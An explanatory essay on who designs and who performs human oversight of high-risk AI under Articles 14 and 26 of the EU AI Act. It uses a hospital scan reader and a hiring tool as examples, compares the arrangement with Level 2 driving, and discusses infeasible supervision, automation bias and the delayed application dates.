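# Who designs and who performs human oversight: AI providers and deployers compared with Level 2 driving

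## The two divisions of labour

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system while it works and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, will soon make this a legal duty for a large class of systems. The company that supplies a system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

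Carmakers and drivers have had a similar division of labour for about a decade. In many cars now on the road, a driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while the driver has to keep watching and step in when needed. The manufacturer designs this arrangement and the driver performs the supervision. The crashes, investigations and lawsuits that have followed supply much of the practical evidence on how responsibility is assigned when one party designs the supervision and another has to carry it out.

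In hospitals and on motorways, the hard case is a supervision task that nobody could have performed reliably. If the supervisor fails at it and someone gets hurt, it is far from obvious that the supervisor should be held responsible.

### A hospital buys a scan reader

The oversight duties apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system is generally high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. The category also includes AI that bears on the safety of products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys, medical devices and cars.

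For products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions that a system must meet. The AI must be a product under one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, roughly a check by an outside body before it goes on sale. Safety components include any part whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its maker intended it for. The Commission's example is an AI system that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance to save energy, which is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. An AI lane-assistance system that a carmaker offers for comfort also qualifies, because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision.

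A hospital might buy software that reads CT scans of the head, marks suspicious regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding in the brain. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool of this kind to illustrate its framework for human oversight. Such software is a medical device, and the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the vast majority of AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software, need the involvement of a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products) and are therefore high-risk. As the law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement, such as a doctor's review, does not affect this classification, and the law requires oversight because a system is high-risk.

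The software company is the provider. The current text of the Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes marked, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A hospital that wrote its own scan reader and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

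The hospital assigns a radiologist to check the software's output. This radiologist is the overseer, the person the deployer assigns to watch the system and correct or stop it. The Act has no single noun for the role and refers to the natural persons "to whom human oversight is assigned". In practice, several people may share the job. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, frontline doctors read scans with the tool's help, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. In the simplest case, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a single patient, which Gaube and colleagues also count as real-time oversight.

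Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider must build in the oversight measures or identify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated output), interpret the output, override it, and stop the system safely.

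Article 26, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, in which the provider explains the system's purpose and proper use. The deployer must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities.

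Neither article extends duties beyond the hospital to the radiologist personally. Employment contracts, professional rules and the general law of negligence may well impose such duties.

### Level 2 driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both at once, while the driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for driving. Level 2 is the highest level that requires continuous human supervision. From Level 3 upwards the system monitors the road itself while it is engaged, although at Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request.

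The levels describe who does what, not how well the system drives. A system that could drive a thousand kilometres without a mistake would still be Level 2 if the manufacturer designed it for a driver to supervise. This matters because a driver can come to think the car is good enough to need no supervision, even though the driver's role is still to supervise it.

| | Scan reader in a hospital | Level 2 car |
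|---|---|---|
| Who builds the system | The provider | The manufacturer |
| Who sets the conditions of use | The provider, in the instructions for use; the hospital decides staffing and caseload | The manufacturer, in the manual and the software's limits; the driver decides when to switch it on |
| Who watches | The radiologist whom the hospital assigns | The driver |
| Who can stop it | The radiologist, by overriding a result; the hospital, by suspending the system | The driver, by braking, steering or switching it off |

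The hospital can train its radiologists, reduce their caseloads or hire another one, and it can take the system out of use if the results look wrong. No organisation has an equivalent role for a privately owned car, so the driver supervises the system alone, usually without any training in how to do it.

### When nobody could have done the supervising

Infeasible supervision is a supervision task that a competent, trained and supported person could not reliably perform because of how the system or the task was set up.

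"Reliably" refers to how a capable person would do over many attempts at the same task, so a single failure or success proves little. Competent radiologists miss things on manageable lists, and a driver may occasionally catch an error that almost everyone would miss. The words "competent, trained and supported" distinguish bad staffing from bad design. If a hospital asks an administrator with no medical training to check brain scans, the check will fail, but a radiologist in the same role might have managed it easily. The cause must also lie in the set-up, so a driver who climbs into the back seat for a nap has not shown that the task was infeasible. A driver whose attention fades after an hour in which the car needed no help is a harder case, because the set-up contributed to the lapse.

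The definition is deliberately close to the wording of Article 26. A hospital can choose a well-trained radiologist and give that person full authority to overrule the software, but oversight can still fail because the errors are not visible on the screen or come too fast. Gaube and colleagues list what should happen when effective oversight is "impossible or infeasible" among the fundamental questions still to be answered. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

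Supervision can become infeasible for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Oversight can fail because the human has too little time to react. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres every second. If the first visible sign of a steering error comes two seconds before impact, the driver has some 60 metres in which to notice it, understand it and respond. Skill helps only slightly, because the limit is the time between an error becoming visible and doing harm. Gaube and colleagues make the related point that handover, the form of oversight in which a human takes over from a failing system, works only if the human already understands the situation well enough. A driver who must first work out what is going on has less than two seconds left to respond. The problem is usually milder for a radiologist reading scans, because a doubtful scan can wait for a second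 look, though there may be less time for this in an emergency department at night.

Supervision can also fail because people cannot sustain their attention. The overseer watches a system that is nearly always right and has to stay ready for the rare moment when it is wrong. They may have ample time to react, provided that they are still looking. This failure occurs well before anyone has to make a decision. Whether people can follow an instruction to pay attention for hours is an empirical question. Gaube and colleagues point out that research on people working with automation, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, goes back decades.

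The last is too many cases, or too little information per case. Suppose a radiologist must check 120 scans in an eight-hour day. That leaves four minutes per scan with no breaks, or two if the hospital doubles the list. At some point the radiologist is signing off on scans without really checking them. The same thing can happen with a short list if the software shows only a score. The radiologist can then tell a good score from a bad one only by reading the whole scan from scratch, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Gaube and colleagues write that the success of error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them and on whether the available interventions work. A conscientious radiologist can supply the ability to identify errors, but the other two depend heavily on the software and the hospital's procedures.

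These causes can overlap, as when a tired driver faces a sudden error, but the distinction matters because different parties can remove different causes. Hiring a second radiologist shortens the list, but the provider decides what the screen displays. Similarly, a second person watching the road does little to make up for a two-second warning.

### When the rules apply

None of the Act's oversight duties apply yet, so no authority or court has applied Article 14 or Article 26. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Article 113 in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems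 and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The hospital's scan reader is a medical device, so it falls under the later date.

The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and certification arrangements as the reasons. The standards matter to providers because a system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Providers therefore do not yet have an official standard that defines "effectively overseen"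 in engineering terms.

Even after 2028, the rules will not cover every system. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore install a scan reader in 2027 and use it for years without either article applying, provided the supplier doesn't significantly change the design.

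The position of medical devices is unsettled. The amendment allows the Commission to limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. It does not allow the Commission to limit Article 26 in this way, so the provider's duties could shrink while the hospital's stay the same. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 would go further and move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the high-risk requirements do not apply. The July 2026 amendment did not make this change, and the Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* still lists medical devices in Section A.

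Motor vehicles are already in Section B, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to cars, even where an AI driving system counts as high-risk. Level 2 driving is therefore only a comparison here.

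## What the provider must build

Annex III covers recruitment, so the oversight duties will apply to hiring software in December 2027, eight months before they apply to the hospital's scan reader. A hiring tool is also a simpler case than a medical device because it isn't covered by a separate product-safety law. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a tool usually works. The software extracts the content of each CV and the job description, turns both into numbers, scores how well they match and draws up a shortlist. Human resources staff make the final decision.

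Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one post. A software company's AI tool gives each a score out of 100, and a recruiter reviews the top 20 before inviting anyone to an interview. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer.

### Why the recruiter does not take the tool out of the high-risk class

The recruiter makes the final decision, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 this does not change the tool's classification, just as a doctor's review does not change the scan reader's. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change.

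Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from high-risk status if they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. According to Data Protection Report, the draft guidelines exempt CV parsers and interview schedulers, although the provider must still register them. Tools that rank or score applicants stay high-risk. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the exemption because software that merely supports a decision can still sway the person making it. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no authority reviews that decision before the system goes on sale.

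The Act defines a system's intended purpose by all the information the provider supplies, including advertising and sales documents as well as the manual. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote those uses. For example, excluding recruitment in the small print would not help a company that sells a "document-ranking assistant" and shows ranked CVs on its home page.

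The definition of intended purpose also affects oversight because it includes the conditions of use. The draft says that intended purpose matters for judging whether a system meets the high-risk requirements, as well as for classifying it. If a provider promises in a brochure that one recruiter can get through 2,000 applications in four hours, the recruiter has about seven seconds for each. Arguably, the provider must then make oversight work at that pace.

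The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026, and the European Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also promised separate guidelines during 2026 on the high-risk requirements themselves. Those would be the natural place to explain Article 14, but they do not seem to have appeared either.

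### What "effectively overseen" means

Article 14(1) requires the provider to make a system, including its interface, that people can effectively oversee. The Act does not define "effectively". Because the duty concerns the product, a provider can breach it before any recruiter makes a mistake, and a recruiter's mistake does not by itself prove a breach.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a hiring tool, the main risk is discrimination. The aim covers in particular risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. In practice, the overseer has to catch the errors that the provider could not eliminate, some of which will be hard for anyone to spot.

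The aim covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A provider may write in the manual that recruiters must read every application in full, knowing that many will look only at the score. Relying on the score alone is then foreseeable misuse. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as requiring providers to anticipate such misuse and to apply measures that reflect the state of the art. So a provider cannot assume that every recruiter will be diligent and leave the employer to deal with those who aren't.

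### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies. Punzi and colleagues point out that extracting information from CVs remains difficult because their layouts vary so much. Suppose the tool fails to read a sidebar where an applicant lists ten years of relevant work. The recruiter sees a score of 41 and has no reason to question it. If the screen shows the extracted work history next to the original CV, the recruiter can see the omission in a few seconds.

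Unfairness is harder to monitor because it rarely shows in a single application. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider sets its own fairness threshold, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed its threshold. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, so the recruiter can learn very little from a single vacancy. This kind of error becomes visible only when results are added up over many vacancies, which is much easier for software than for a recruiter with a stack of CVs.

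The second ability is to remain aware of automation bias. Its meaning is disputed, and how much the provider has to do depends on the interpretation.

The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. In many tools, a score of 82 is closer to a measure of how similar the CV is to the job description, once the software has turned both into lists of numbers. It is easy to misread as an 82% chance that the applicant will do well in the job. An applicant who copies phrases from the advertisement may score well on such a measure. A recruiter who knows this will treat the score with more caution, and the provider is best placed to explain it. Punzi and colleagues note that older methods based on weighted keywords are comparatively transparent, while newer ones capture more of the meaning of a text. A provider that moves to a newer method may therefore have to do more to make the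 scores understandable.

The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A button that moves an applicant up the list lets the recruiter override the ranking, but reversing a decision depends on timing. If the tool emails rejections as soon as it ranks the applicants, the recruiter can still change the ranking but cannot easily bring back someone who has accepted another job. Holding the emails for a few days would give the recruiter time to reverse a rejection.

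Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system or bring it to a stop in a safe state. For a machine tool, that usually means the blade has stopped moving. For hiring software, it might mean that all 400 applications remain intact, no rejections go out and the recruiter can carry on by hand.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not cover hiring tools, and the rest of Article 14 does not set a number of overseers or a step that must come before any action, so the provider of a hiring tool has only the general wording to work from.

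### Building a measure in or handing it over

Under Article 14(3), the provider can either, "when technically feasible", build an oversight measure into the system or identify one that is appropriate for the deployer to carry out. The provider can also do both.

In the hiring example, the recruiter reviews the top 20 applicants and never sees the other 380. If the tool has wrongly ranked a strong applicant 215th, the recruiter won't discover the error by reviewing the shortlist, however carefully. Checking a sample of the low-ranked applications is a sensible oversight measure.

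The provider could build a review of low-ranked applications into the tool. The tool would pick 20 of them at random, hide their scores, prompt the recruiter for an independent judgement, record any disagreements and hold back all rejection emails until the recruiter had finished. Alternatively, the provider could write in the instructions for use that "the deployer should regularly review a sample of low-ranked applications."

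The recruiter has to read the applications whether the check is built into the tool or only described in the manual. At ten minutes each, 20 applications per vacancy and 50 vacancies a month come to about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. The employer will notice this workload as soon as it tries a tool with the check built in. If the tool has only the sentence in the manual, the employer has to design the sampling, find the hours and make sure the review happens, and a busy department can let it lapse unnoticed. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so by writing that sentence the provider turns part of its own design problem into the employer's legal duty.

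The phrase "either one or both" suggests that the provider may freely choose the cheaper option of leaving oversight measures to the deployer. The words "when technically feasible" suggest that the provider should build in whatever measures it can, since they would otherwise be redundant: nobody can build a measure that is technically infeasible. Article 9, on risk management, supports this second reading. It requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the risks that remain, and to give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. Product safety usually follows the same order, with a guard on the blade before a warning label. The argument is not conclusive, because a provider could reply that a deployer's sample check is itself one of the controls that Article 9 allows.

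Even on the more permissive reading, the provider must identify any measure it leaves to the deployer before the sale, so it cannot leave the employer to work out how to oversee the tool. The measure must also be appropriate for the deployer to carry out. A multinational with a team of analysts could run a monthly statistical audit for discrimination, but a bakery chain with one human resources manager probably could not. The measures as a whole must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A tool that rejects applicants automatically therefore needs more oversight than a tool that only sorts applications into a reading order.

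Article 9 also requires the provider to judge that the residual risk, the risk that remains after all its measures, is acceptable. In doing so, the provider must consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and the context in which the deployer will probably use the system. If the risk is acceptable only when recruiters understand selection-rate statistics, and most recruiters do not, the provider has not complied with Article 9.

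Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, known circumstances that may create risks, and the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. An employer that reads these instructions before buying the system can at least see how much work it would be taking on.

However, the instructions are limited by what the provider knows. Punzi and colleagues, who developed a compliance checklist with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, look at hiring tools that run on another company's general-purpose AI model. The maker of the hiring tool remains responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. If it can't, the employer also lacks that information and may find it hard to maintain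 meaningful oversight.

### How compliance is checked before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must go through a conformity assessment, declare that the system complies, affix the CE mark and register it in an EU database. For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, the assessment under Article 43 is an internal check in which the provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation. No notified body is involved, although the scan reader will usually need one. A hiring-software company therefore decides for itself whether a recruiter can effectively oversee its product. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can challenge that decision later.

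It is not clear what a good check would look like. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts oversight with matters such as documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, which an assessor can check against thresholds or a checklist. Effective oversight is harder to assess this way. An assessor can quickly confirm that the hiring tool has an override button, but finding out whether recruiters press it when they should would take a trial with real recruiters and applications whose correct ranking is already known.

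A harmonised standard is meant to help providers comply, but following one creates a presumption of compliance only once a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations for use until the standards arrive. In December 2025 it still referred to a single draft standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight together.

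By August 2026 human oversight had its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of that draft, has sections on several problems that Article 14 leaves open, including the time available to react and overload. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Two other sections cover the conditions under which a provider may rely on measures carried out by the deployer, and limits to residual risk. If the final clauses are strict, they could narrow the choice that Article 14(3) seems to allow. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British counterpart, describes the document as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and as not specific to any sector. A hiring-software company is therefore unlikely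 to find in it how many applications a recruiter can properly review in a day.

The public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Publication could follow fairly quickly if the vote was favourable. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the European standards bodies agreed to let key AI standards skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry. This leaves fewer chances to object to a text that will carry considerable legal weight. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are written.

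### Is a warning about automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify. A hiring-software company would then add a line to the manual, or a banner above the ranking, telling recruiters that people tend to trust scores too much, and would do nothing more.

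They reject this reading because Article 14(1) uses the word "effectively". If oversight has to be effective, they argue, then every measure that supports it should be judged by its effectiveness, and a duty to raise awareness would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether awareness had risen. Where awareness is not enough to keep automation bias in check, the provider should have to adopt proportionate measures that the evidence supports. If the bias still occurred, that could then serve as evidence that the provider, or the deployer, had failed in its duty.

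For the hiring tool, such measures might go well beyond a banner. Laux and Ruschemeier mention ideas for reducing implicit bias in American courts, such as slowing decisions, simplifying the task and keeping records that can reveal a pattern. A provider could adapt these by hiding the score until the recruiter has noted a first impression, or by flagging a recruiter who has agreed with the tool 300 times in a row.

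The text gives the narrower reading a good deal of support. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of a "possible tendency", but it does not require the provider to remove or reduce that tendency. "Enable" suggests giving overseers the means and leaving it up to them what to do with those means. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" softens the duty further. The legislators also had stronger language available, since an earlier European Parliament opinion, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, called for safety by design and meaningful oversight to "overcome" automation bias. That contrast is only weak evidence, however, because the wording on awareness dates from the Commission's first draft in 2021 and, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge, the legislative history explains very little.

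The wider reading also faces practical objections. One decision can rarely show that a recruiter was biased, because a recruiter who agrees with the tool may simply think it is right. Re-running the decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine the information that overseers received or the time stamps on their decisions. A recruiter who confirmed 200 rankings in ten minutes would be hard to defend. A less extreme record might be inconclusive, especially in hiring, where people disagree about who the best applicant was.

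A provider whose liability depended on automation bias might also warn too much, filling the screen with doubts about its own scores until recruiters began to ignore good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier raise this risk themselves and point out that it could harm applicants. They would prefer the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. The draft standard has separate sections on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, which suggests that providers would have to do more than warn users.

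The narrower reading is probably right about Article 14(4)(b) taken alone, but a provider that satisfies it may still fall short of Article 14(1). The five abilities are listed "for the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs, and nothing in the Act makes the list a complete definition of effective oversight. The provider's own trials might show recruiters approving almost every ranking, including deliberately bad ones, with the warning banner in full view. The banner may satisfy the duty to enable awareness, but the provider would still find it very difficult to argue that recruiters can effectively oversee the tool, as Article 14(1) requires.

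Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a commentary on Article 14 by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law there. She groups the requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. The recruiter needs the power to depart from the ranking, an understanding of what the scores mean, and working conditions that allow the use of both. A provider can supply much of the authority and comprehension through buttons and explanations. It has only partial control over the working conditions, but a screen that presents 400 applicants as a queue to clear does affect them.

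Fink also argues that oversight works best when people get tasks they can perform well. In her view, humans are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but they can hear the person affected by a decision. A provider that accepted this view might put less effort into having recruiters second-guess scores and more into letting rejected applicants point out what the tool missed.

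### May a provider sell a system that nobody could oversee?

Article 14 does not expressly ban selling a system that people cannot effectively oversee, but there is a fairly strong case for reading such a ban into it. Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee the system, and it does not contain the qualifications found elsewhere in the article. "When technically feasible" applies to measures that the provider builds in, and "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the five abilities. Article 16 obliges providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Article 14(1) requirement. If a competent, trained and supported person could not reliably oversee the system in a particular use, the system does not meet the requirement, and the provider may not put it on the market for that use.

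A provider would have several replies. Article 14(2) refers to preventing or minimising risks, and minimising implies that some will remain. Article 8 tells providers to meet the requirements in light of the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a provider could claim that oversight is effective if it is as good as current methods allow. The Parliament also conceded in its earlier opinion that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. The legislators nevertheless required oversight of every high-risk system. They may have meant to keep systems off the market when a human in the loop is infeasible, or expected oversight of those systems to take some other form.

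A system can be too fast for anyone to correct in the moment and still be open to effective oversight by other means. The draft standard points this way, because it has a section on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, which would be odd if every such system were unlawful. Article 14(1) refers to the whole period in which the system is in use, so a weekly review could count. That may be good enough for the hiring tool, since the employer can often still call a wrongly rejected applicant. But if a system can cause a fatal injury in half a second, a weekly review can only prevent later deaths, and it is a stretch to call that effective oversight.

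The stricter reading is less drastic than it sounds, because it applies to a system together with its conditions of use. The hiring tool that leaves a recruiter seven seconds per application would fail, but the same software might pass if the provider capped each recruiter's daily caseload, held back the rejections and stopped advertising the speed. Laux and Ruschemeier do not address the question of sale, but their insistence that oversight must actually work points toward the stricter reading. A court could take years to confirm or reject that reading. The standard may settle the matter in practice much sooner, because a provider that follows the standard's clause on infeasible intervention would be presumed to comply.

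## What the deployer must do

An employer that buys the hiring tool becomes its deployer and takes on the duties in Article 26. The July 2026 amendments did not change these duties, since the list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's edition has no entry for Article 26. The article has twelve paragraphs in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, and the ones on oversight roughly follow the order in which a deployer uses a system, from reading the manual to switching the tool off.

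### Following the instructions

Under Article 26(1), the employer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the tool in line with its instructions for use. Emailing the manual to the recruiters would hardly be enough. If the manual requires rejection emails to be held for three days, the employer could lock that setting so that a recruiter in a hurry cannot switch it off. If it requires a review of low-ranked applications, somebody needs time in their working week to do it.

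How much the employer must do depends heavily on how the provider wrote the instructions. "Regularly review a sample of low-ranked applications" does not specify a sample size, so an employer with 50 vacancies a month could say it had followed the instructions whether it read 20 low-ranked applications per vacancy (1,000 a month) or five (250 a month). If the tool has wrongly ranked 2% of these applicants low, the larger sample should contain about 20 errors and the smaller one about five. Five errors might look like bad luck, but 20 could be enough to show that the tool misreads a certain CV layout.

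An employer can also follow the instructions and still break other laws. For example, it can discriminate even though its tool stays within the provider's published fairness threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider's threshold, such as the 80% rule for selection rates, does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead. They note that this law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition.

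Under Article 26(4), the employer must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. In hiring, the employer usually writes the job description against which the tool scores each CV. If the description asks for a certificate the job no longer requires, the resulting bad ranking is the employer's fault, even if the software works perfectly.

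### Choosing the overseer

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these four terms, but the word "necessary" ties them to the task. A recruiter who has only hired shop staff may be highly competent at that work but unable to see that a hiring tool has undervalued an engineer.

Article 4 contains a separate duty on AI literacy, which already applies but which the EU weakened in July 2026. Deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones, as the reason for the change. The standard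 in Article 26(2) is unchanged, so the recruiter who oversees the ranking must still have the necessary training, even though the employer may have some latitude over what its accountants know about AI.

A deployer can give someone authority on paper but make it hard to use. For example, a recruiter may be allowed to move any applicant up the list but have to write a justification each time, while accepting the ranking takes one click. If the recruiter's manager also counts vacancies filled per week, the recruiter has little real authority. In an opinion piece for The Next Web, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that the Act requires a person who can override the system while "the systems penalize exactly that person". McClune's evidence is mostly anecdotal and describes companies that let senior staff go and now pay them as contractors to supervise the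 software that replaced them. Still, contractors whose renewal depends on speed have an obvious reason not to slow the work down.

Support, the broadest of the four terms, could include enough time per case, a colleague to consult, someone who can run the selection statistics, and a manager who backs the recruiter when an override turns out to be wrong.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities. The employer decides whether to use one recruiter or a central team, employees or contractors, and how long each case should take. The Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case.

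An employer seems to be free to choose how to carry out an oversight measure, but not whether to. The text gives some support to the argument that staffing is entirely the employer's own business, because it says that the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 are "without prejudice" to the deployer's freedom. But that freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If an employer could assign one exhausted recruiter to 2,000 applications, the phrase "necessary support" would also have no meaning.

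The same paragraph preserves the deployer's other duties under EU and national law. One comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which generally prohibits purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, subject to exceptions such as consent. In its SCHUFA judgment, on a German credit-scoring agency, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the score had decisively determined the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise. An employer could therefore assign a well-trained recruiter, satisfy Article 26(2) and still breach data protection law because the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking.

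### Monitoring, reporting and suspending

Once the tool is running, Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to pass information back to the provider. The employer has no express duty to track how often recruiters override the ranking if the instructions do not mention it. The employer must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, which may exclude many of them if the tool runs in the provider's cloud.

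The most drastic duty is to suspend the system and report the problem without undue delay once the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk. The Act borrows its definition of "risk" from product safety law, under which the danger must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose, so a few odd rankings are not enough. However, the deployer does not need proof, since "reason to consider" and "may" are low thresholds.

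Suppose a hospital's radiologists notice that its scan-reading software misses small bleeds in images from a new scanner, which the manual lists as compatible. The hospital cannot keep using the software while it waits for a fix. The radiologists have to go back to reading scans without it, which is manageable if the hospital still has enough radiologists. If it cut radiology posts when it bought the software, suspending use will be very expensive, and the hospital will be tempted not to look closely for reasons to suspend.

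The words "in accordance with the instructions" limit the suspension duty to dangers that remain even when the deployer follows the provider's instructions. If the manual caps the caseload at 60 scans a day and the hospital assigns 120, the hospital breaches Article 26(1) by not using the system as instructed, and the remedy is to return to 60. The suspension duty should apply when the system's design makes supervision infeasible and the resulting danger is serious enough.

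The deployer must immediately report a serious incident to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory shortlist might qualify. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73, which covers the provider's own incident reports, applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. Police forces need not disclose sensitive operational data, and financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

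The remaining paragraphs of Article 26 mostly concern other people's right to know. An employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used, so the employer has to inform applicants about the hiring tool. Public authorities must register their use and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Deployers must use the provider's information for any required data protection impact assessment, and cooperate with the authorities. Police who use biometric identification to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

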